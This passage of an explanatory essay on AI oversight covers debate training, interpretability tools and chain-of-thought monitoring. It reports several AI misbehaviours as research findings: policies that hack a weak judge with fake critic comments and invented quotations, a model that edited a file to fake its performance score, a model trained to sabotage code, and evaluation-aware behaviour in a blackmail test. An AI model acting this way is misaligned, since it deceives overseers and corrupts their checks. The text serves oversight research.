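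Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they answered alone. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge, while debate beat collaboration by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two. They ran this comparison with only one pair of debaters. The result suggests that debate needs a judge with some minimum ability, but the weakest judge also had the largest gap in ability with the debaters, which could also explain the result.

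Collaboration can work with weak judges because it relies on them very little. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. A less capable judge could have done the same. But this also means the judge offers almost no protection when both models agree on something false. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which is what oversight is supposed to check.

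### Training a policy against a frozen judge

None of these 2026 experiments trained the debaters. They prompted models to argue with the ability they already had, whereas training reinforces whatever wins debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters on competition mathematics, using a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen so that training never updated it.

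The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level but soon overtook it, so the experiment imitates a company that uses its previous model to supervise the next one. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

They compared three ways of rewarding the policy.

- **A single player.** The policy writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in favour.
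- **Debate.** A critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. If the proposer's share of the votes is r, the critic's reward is 1 − r.
- **Verified rewards.** A program compares the final answer with the correct one. This is roughly the best that a perfect judge could achieve.

The single player soon learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the experiments on reward overoptimisation. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

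With debate, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed close to that level. The single player peaked at 72.6%, and verified rewards led to 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the performance gap between the single player and verified rewards.

The gain of two percentage points is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers pooled three single-player runs and four debate runs, and had only one run with verified rewards. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

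The results after the peak matter more. The single player's peak accuracy was 72.6%, but the researchers could identify that point only because they had the answers. Developers without the answers would see the reward still rising and would probably continue past the peak. With debate, they could stop at almost any later point and lose little accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also found that tricks for fooling the judge generalize to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. They compared rewards on training problems with rewards on held-out problems, and the gap was large with verified rewards but much smaller with a judge. Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, while each mathematical technique helps with only some of them. If so, the policy may need only a few problems on which it can fool the judge to learn a trick that works on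 every question.

Two other methods failed to protect the judge. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to hack the judge faster. When the policy had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### One set of weights, two unequal jobs

A single model played both proposer and critic, so training updated the same weights for both roles, which should have kept the debaters equally capable. In preliminary runs, however, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias, a tendency to find longer text more convincing.

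Both debaters share weights and so have the same knowledge of mathematics, but the proposer has to solve the problem and persuade the judge that the solution is right, while the critic only has to create doubt. The critic also gained more from length than the proposer did. A likely reason is that the critic spoke last, so nobody answered its objections. Verbosity bias does not explain the difference, since the proposer could write at length too. A 2018 reply to Garrabrant's post anticipated this kind of imbalance between roles by raising asymmetric games.

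The imbalance also weakens the training signal. Suppose, as an invented example, that correct solutions win 80% of the judge's votes and wrong ones win 30%. The proposer's reward is then 0.5 higher for a correct solution. If a dominant critic reduces those shares to 4% and 2%, the difference falls to 0.02, so the reward barely favors correct solutions. Generative adversarial networks can fail for the same reason.

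Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single player's to keep training stable. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy held up. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error properly.

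The researchers now think that debate training by default teaches the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Debate on its own is therefore not robust to relative scale, even when the debaters are copies of one model. Training can make a critic much more persuasive without making it more truthful. This answers a question left open by the Elo study, in which prompted debaters did not become more persuasive as their general ability rose.

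Developers can detect this kind of failure without an answer key, because the win rates show when a critic wins nearly every debate. If the game were more balanced, the verdicts could get worse more slowly without the win rates revealing it.

The critic learned to follow its reward instead of its instructions. One prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against them. After training, both versions rarely conceded, pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and criticized ambiguous wording in the problem.

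The same thing happened when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is encouraging, but the test is mild because an instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn. A policy that had acquired a hidden aim through earlier training might be harder to correct.

Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from stages only 5% of the training run apart. Both sides improved early and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. Because the stages were so close together, the comparison would be most likely to reveal fairly quick cycles.

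### A weaker judge and another round

To test the effect of a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems independently. The single player hacked the weakened judge very quickly. Debate resisted hacking for longer, and debate with a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critic, resisted it longest.

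With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Another round of argument can therefore partly make up for a judge's weakness. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference, apparently because one critique was already enough to keep that judge reliable.

The transcripts were less reassuring than the accuracy results. The critic learned to bluff the weakened judge by making up quotations, falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and putting its accusations in capital letters. The proposer responded in the rebuttal with bold type and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence for longer debates, but acknowledge that neither debater behaved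 as they had hoped.

Weakening the judge lowers its absolute ability and also widens the gap between it and the policy. In the pair notation used earlier, the experiment moves from (1, 1) to something like (1, 0.5), so either change could have caused the worse results. Separating their effects would take at least two more conditions, one that strengthens the policy and keeps the judge fixed, and one that weakens both.

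A further experiment suggests that the judge's ability to use an argument is a bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This resembles the second part of Elasky's condition, since a critic may know that a solution is wrong and still be unable to get the judge to act on it.

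*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also found that longer debates are harder to hack. The experiments used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters. Strong selection could overfit to the judge, and extra rounds reduced this overfitting when it occurred. This is compatible with Elasky's experiment, where rebuttals didn't help, because nobody there was optimising against the judge. An extra round seems to help mainly when the judge is weak or being optimised against.

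The two groups disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues got about the same improvement from optimising the proposer against a fixed critic as from optimising both sides. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that training both together is essential. Choosing among a few samples is a much milder form of optimisation than a long training run, so a fixed critic may be adequate until the proposer learns what that critic misses.

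### Gains alongside judge hacking

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result from a similar design in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They also used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

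Kenton and colleagues think the difference comes from the choice of problems. They say the policy in Wells and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could solve most of its problems at the start, and the judge could already recognise most of the correct solutions. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the policy by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. A critic with few real errors to find has more incentive to invent some. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

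The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In both, debate made the proposer more accurate, and the critic found weaknesses in the judge when it was free to do so. The stable verdicts in Google DeepMind's study depended on word limits that the researchers chose after watching the critic take over.

### Only checkable answers

Every study that trained debaters used questions with known answers, from reading comprehension to mathematics. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used verifiable tasks, on long texts, to train language models in the prover-estimator game. In their subtitle, they call the problem they studied incentive misalignment, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

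Mathematics may help debate in some ways and hinder it in others. Arithmetic errors are objective, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a research plan is wise, so a persuasive but mistaken critic should find it easier to mislead a judge about the plan. But Google DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. A judge who accepted that the critic had found a bad step still had to work out the answer independently. In theory, the judge only has to check the one disputed step, so this extra work removes much of debate's expected advantage.

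The capability gap in the trained experiments was also modest. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems and the best policy about three quarters. The judge and the policy had similar designs and training data, so they may have been easier to match than a human and a superhuman model.

Developers most need debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where they have no known answers to check against. Kenton and colleagues plan to try it on such tasks next. But they discovered the single player's hacking by comparing its rewards with the correct answers, and they confirmed in the same way that debate had prevented it. Without known answers, the judge's satisfaction would rise or hold steady under both policies, and developers would need other evidence to tell them apart.

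## Interpretability: larger networks, partial readings and model-written explanations

Some of that evidence could come from inside the network. If researchers can trace the internal steps that produced a solution, they can check whether the policy solved the problem or only learned what the judge accepts, even when nobody knows the right answer. Interpretability can therefore make an overseer better at evaluating the policy without making it better at the task.

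In *Interpretability* (2021), a brief written for a research funding programme, Chris Olah describes the goal as reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. Auditors could then catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. Olah distinguishes these from known problems, which are easier because auditors already have some idea what to look for.

### How the tools work

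Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. The model's activations are the numbers these components produce for a given text.

Circuit analysis is the search for the components of a model that produce a particular behaviour. In a common test called activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, so that the right answer is B for the first and C for the second. They then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first and check whether the model's answer shifts towards C. If it does, that component carries information about the answer.

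Individual neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (a penalty for using many features),

so a larger λ gives shorter descriptions that leave more out. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

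A list of active features doesn't show how the model uses them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use attribution graphs to trace the connections between features. They train a feature-based substitute for the model's MLPs, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one prompt, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute model, they also tested the real one. When they replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

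### Olah's curve

Developers who want to rely on these tools need to know whether more capable models are harder to read. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes a curve that Olah had sketched of readability against capability. Olah commented that the post was a fairly accurate account of his views. The curve has four parts:

1. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, for example, the coefficients give the weight of each input.
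2. Readability dips in somewhat stronger models. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and make do with confused ones.
3. Readability then rises until about human level, as the concepts become crisper. Olah's example is that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to read than AlexNet, a less capable one.
4. Beyond human level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and readability falls.

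If the curve is right, interpretability has an unusual problem with scaling down, because a weaker model can be harder to interpret than a stronger one. Researchers who test their tools on small models may be working in the dip, where a tool's failure is weak evidence about how it would perform on larger models. The curve's third part is reassuring about scaling up, but only up to a point.

Hubinger thinks the curve falls at the end because it assumes a human overseer. He finds it plausible that with an amplified overseer, readability would keep rising or level off. The final fall would then be a problem of relative scale, because the model improves while its reader stays the same. Olah's description is compatible with this. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would be on the curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He expected the downward slope to consist of abstractions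 that are very useful to anyone who can absorb them but take more and more effort to understand.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, found the evidence for the curve weak. Image classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. Even clear concepts may be hard to recover, just as people easily understand each other's concepts but neuroscientists cannot identify them from the wiring of a brain.

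Filan also suggested Go as a test. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been publicly available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs.

Filan's objection distinguishes how clear a model's concepts are from how hard they are to extract. Better tools can make extraction easier without any change to the model, so a single curve cannot predict how readable future models will be.

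### From Chinchilla to Claude

An early test on a large model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), gave mixed results. It examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the version of GPT-2 used in a well-known earlier study of circuits.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" examines how Chinchilla turns its knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the letter A, B, C or D. Small models cannot do this. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answer. The full model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. Researchers therefore could not have found the circuit that picks the letter by studying a small model and assuming that a large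 one works the same way.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components in all. Only 45 of them accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter, and patching in those 45 recovered almost all of the model's performance. The methods for locating the important components worked on a much larger network.

Explaining what the components do was harder. Some attention heads seemed to select the right letter by its position in the list, using a feature that meant roughly "the Nth item". But this feature only partly explained the heads' behaviour when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters. They also did not investigate how the model determined which answer was right.

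In 2024, researchers began training sparse autoencoders on the largest models. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The reconstructions therefore lost much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors.

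Good reconstruction also doesn't reliably show that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a real network's activations, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against.

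Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with features. Their largest substitute predicted the same next word (or part of a word) as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly demanding because it left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. Errors can also compound from one layer to the next. For example, if each layer had an independent 4% chance of spoiling the prediction, 50% of predictions would remain unspoiled after 17 layers, but only 4% would in an 80-layer network.

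To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original model's exactly. Nobody can interpret those terms, and the substitute can still produce the same output through different computations. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why.

Using a substitute model with 30 million features, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did not measure this rate across model sizes, so it does not show whether success falls as models grow. Concepts that worked the same way in several languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, which supports the rising part of Olah's curve.

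But their most consistent finding was that the model's processing was very complex, even for simple prompts. They concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. Individual concepts in a larger model may therefore become easier to read while the model as a whole becomes harder to understand.

### Does alignment reduce to interpretability?

These results bear on an argument that interpretability alone would solve alignment. If researchers could understand everything an AI thinks and will do, they could catch every problem before it happened, and perhaps build an automatic supervisor to do it for them. Adam Shimi accepts this for complete or nearly complete interpretability, but objects that the argument fails if interpretability is merely good or even great, because the problem may be in the part that researchers cannot read.

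Current tools are far from what the argument needs. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat more hopeful result from a search for the small part of a network that best approximates its full output. A small subnetwork, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the model's most likely next words. This suggests that researchers may not need to read the whole network to explain its usual behaviour. The result is less helpful for safety, because a dangerous action might be one the model rarely takes.

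Lindsey and colleagues write that their method, if used in a safety case, would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their tools raise a false alarm on 1% of safe models. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after they have used the tools. The numbers are illustrative.

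| Chance that the tools detect a dangerous model | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

Even a tool that misses three quarters of dangerous models is useful when it raises an alarm. But when it raises none, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous barely changes, so developers who want reassurance need tools that miss almost nothing. Shimi's objection and the usual reply to it can both be right, because the objection is about reassurance and the reply is that partial readings can still catch particular problems.

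Partial interpretability fails gracefully if developers investigate when a tool raises an alarm and give little weight to the absence of one, but not if they treat a clean result as permission to deploy. Several partial tools could provide more reassurance together. Four tools that each detect a quarter of dangerous models would together miss 32% of them if their misses were independent. Shared blind spots would raise that figure, as with ensembles of reward models.

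### Partial readings in practice

The best-known success of a partial reading came from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and interpretability researchers suspected that this explained the result. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

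*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this case to explain why the team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The Anthropic researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. They got their best result from a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

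The Google DeepMind team does not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work with more time, but it sees several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders have a large approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component did. Many of today's important behaviours come from large models that use tools and reason at length, and most existing techniques struggle with such models.

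Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed the team in its own experiments. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple baselines could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as identifying poor-quality data.

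In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for judging methods by their performance on concrete tasks connected to safety. He told 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work, and that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

To train a probe, researchers need examples of what they are looking for, so a probe can catch only a problem that someone has already thought of. Google DeepMind's team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering unexpected things in a network, such as a hidden goal. This difference matters for scaling down, because developers who have to settle for weaker interpretability may keep much of their ability to detect known problems but lose the ability to detect unknown ones, which were the reason for Olah's 2021 brief.

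Shimi thinks a plausible solution might combine adequate interpretability with a mathematical account of behaviours such as deception, so that researchers know what to look for. Conceptual research would partly make up for incomplete interpretability tools. He objects to the claim that interpretability is enough, because the claim would discourage that research.

### Words that a model might say

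A method from July 2026 reads a small part of the network but may read an important part. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They took 1,000 prompts and calculated how small changes at each layer affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The average of these effects for layer l is a matrix J. If h is the model's activation at that layer, the scores for all the words in its vocabulary are

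softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into words. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words that researchers can simply read. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens before the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

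The patterns that the J-lens picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but in one experiment they affected the model's answers much more than the rest did. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into the part the J-lens can read, which typically had 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. Before it answered, they swapped one part of the item's representation for the same part of another item's. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the readable part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

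The share of a network that a tool reconstructs can therefore be a misleading measure of the tool's usefulness. When the researchers removed the most active readable patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. If dangerous plans need multi-step reasoning, a tool that reads this small part of the network could detect many of them.

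Anthropic reports several safety-related examples. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The J-lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Another test used a model whose training had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of this model's responses, but not at the start of an unmodified model's responses.

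The J-lens also supports the earlier finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never blackmailed the executive in the ordinary version of the test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind.

In the sabotage example, the researchers already knew what was wrong with the model, which makes it easier to recognise a reading as important. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence because it involved a real model before release, but it is a single case, and anyone who checked the edited file would have found the problem. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the J-lens would be enough. Some computation does not pass through the patterns it reads, and some concepts have no single word.

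They also do not know how these patterns change with model size. They mainly studied large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have poorer or less reliable versions of them, or none. If smaller models had none, the J-lens would not be robust to scaling down, though the models it could not read would be less capable of harm.

Developers might also reward a model for having the right activations. Hubinger reports that Olah saw potential in giving feedback on a model's internal process as well as its output, but that Olah and his co-authors had warned that this could lead to a model fooling its overseers. A reading used in the reward is a proxy, and the experiments on reward overoptimisation suggest that it would become less informative the more strongly developers optimised for it.

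### Models that explain models

Reading a network takes a lot of human time. Labelling the 30 million features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study at one minute each would take one person about 250 years, working 2,000 hours a year. A researcher also needs one to two hours to get a clear overall picture from the graph for one prompt, and longer to validate it. Larger models need more features, so developers who want to read a whole network will need other models to do most of the work. Relative scale then compares the explainer with the subject, the model being explained.

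In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-4 saw passages of text with the neuron's activation for each word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text.
3. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions correlated with the real activations.

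Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most explanations scored poorly, and even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

Bills and colleagues also varied the explainer and the subject separately. More capable explainers wrote better explanations of the same subject, but when the explainer stayed the same, scores fell as the subject got larger. An explainer that does not improve will therefore score lower as developers build larger models, though a better explainer can recover some of the loss. The experiment did not establish how much the explainer must improve to keep the score constant as the subject grows.

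The falling scores need not contradict the rising part of Olah's curve, because Bills and colleagues explained neurons instead of concepts. If a larger network spreads its concepts across many neurons, a short explanation of one neuron can fail even though every concept is clear. A weak simulator could also lower the scores in the second step by mispredicting the activations from a good explanation. The result is better evidence about this method than about whether larger models are harder to understand.

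Gurnee and colleagues mention three newer methods that use a model to describe a whole activation in ordinary language. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the same model put it into words. They can train a model to answer questions about activations. They can also train a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description, with training that rewards descriptions from which the activation can be reconstructed.

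These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words cannot. For example, the J-lens might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. But the methods need far more compute than the J-lens, and their output is more likely to contain confabulations, which are claims with no basis in the activation.

When a model describes its own activations, there is no capability gap between explainer and subject, because they are the same model and improve together. But if the model's reports are unreliable, its descriptions of itself may be too. A separate explainer avoids this problem, but its capabilities then have to improve along with the subject's. In either case, reconstructing the activations from the description provides a partial check, since a description that leaves out important information should give a worse reconstruction. This check is less effective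 at catching an invented detail in an otherwise accurate description.

### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can read this chain of thought without access to the network, and Google DeepMind's team lists it among the simple methods researchers should try first. But the model writes this text too, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. This was visible in the attribution graph but not in the written steps.

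Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that reading the chain of thought was much more effective than reading only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A monitor weaker than the model also did better when it had more time to reason, so developers can partly make up for a capability gap with more computation.

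The effect of scaling up on monitoring depended on how developers made the model more capable. At the same level of performance, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Developers could therefore choose the smaller model and accept the higher cost of running it.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found earlier in 2025 that written reasoning was more informative when a task was too hard for the model to do without it. If this pattern holds, monitorability could fall as models become more capable, because they will be able to do more tasks without writing down the steps. Some of this silent work is already visible in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-lens but not in the text.

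A monitor that works well on one model may therefore miss more on the next, so developers would have to retest it on each new model.
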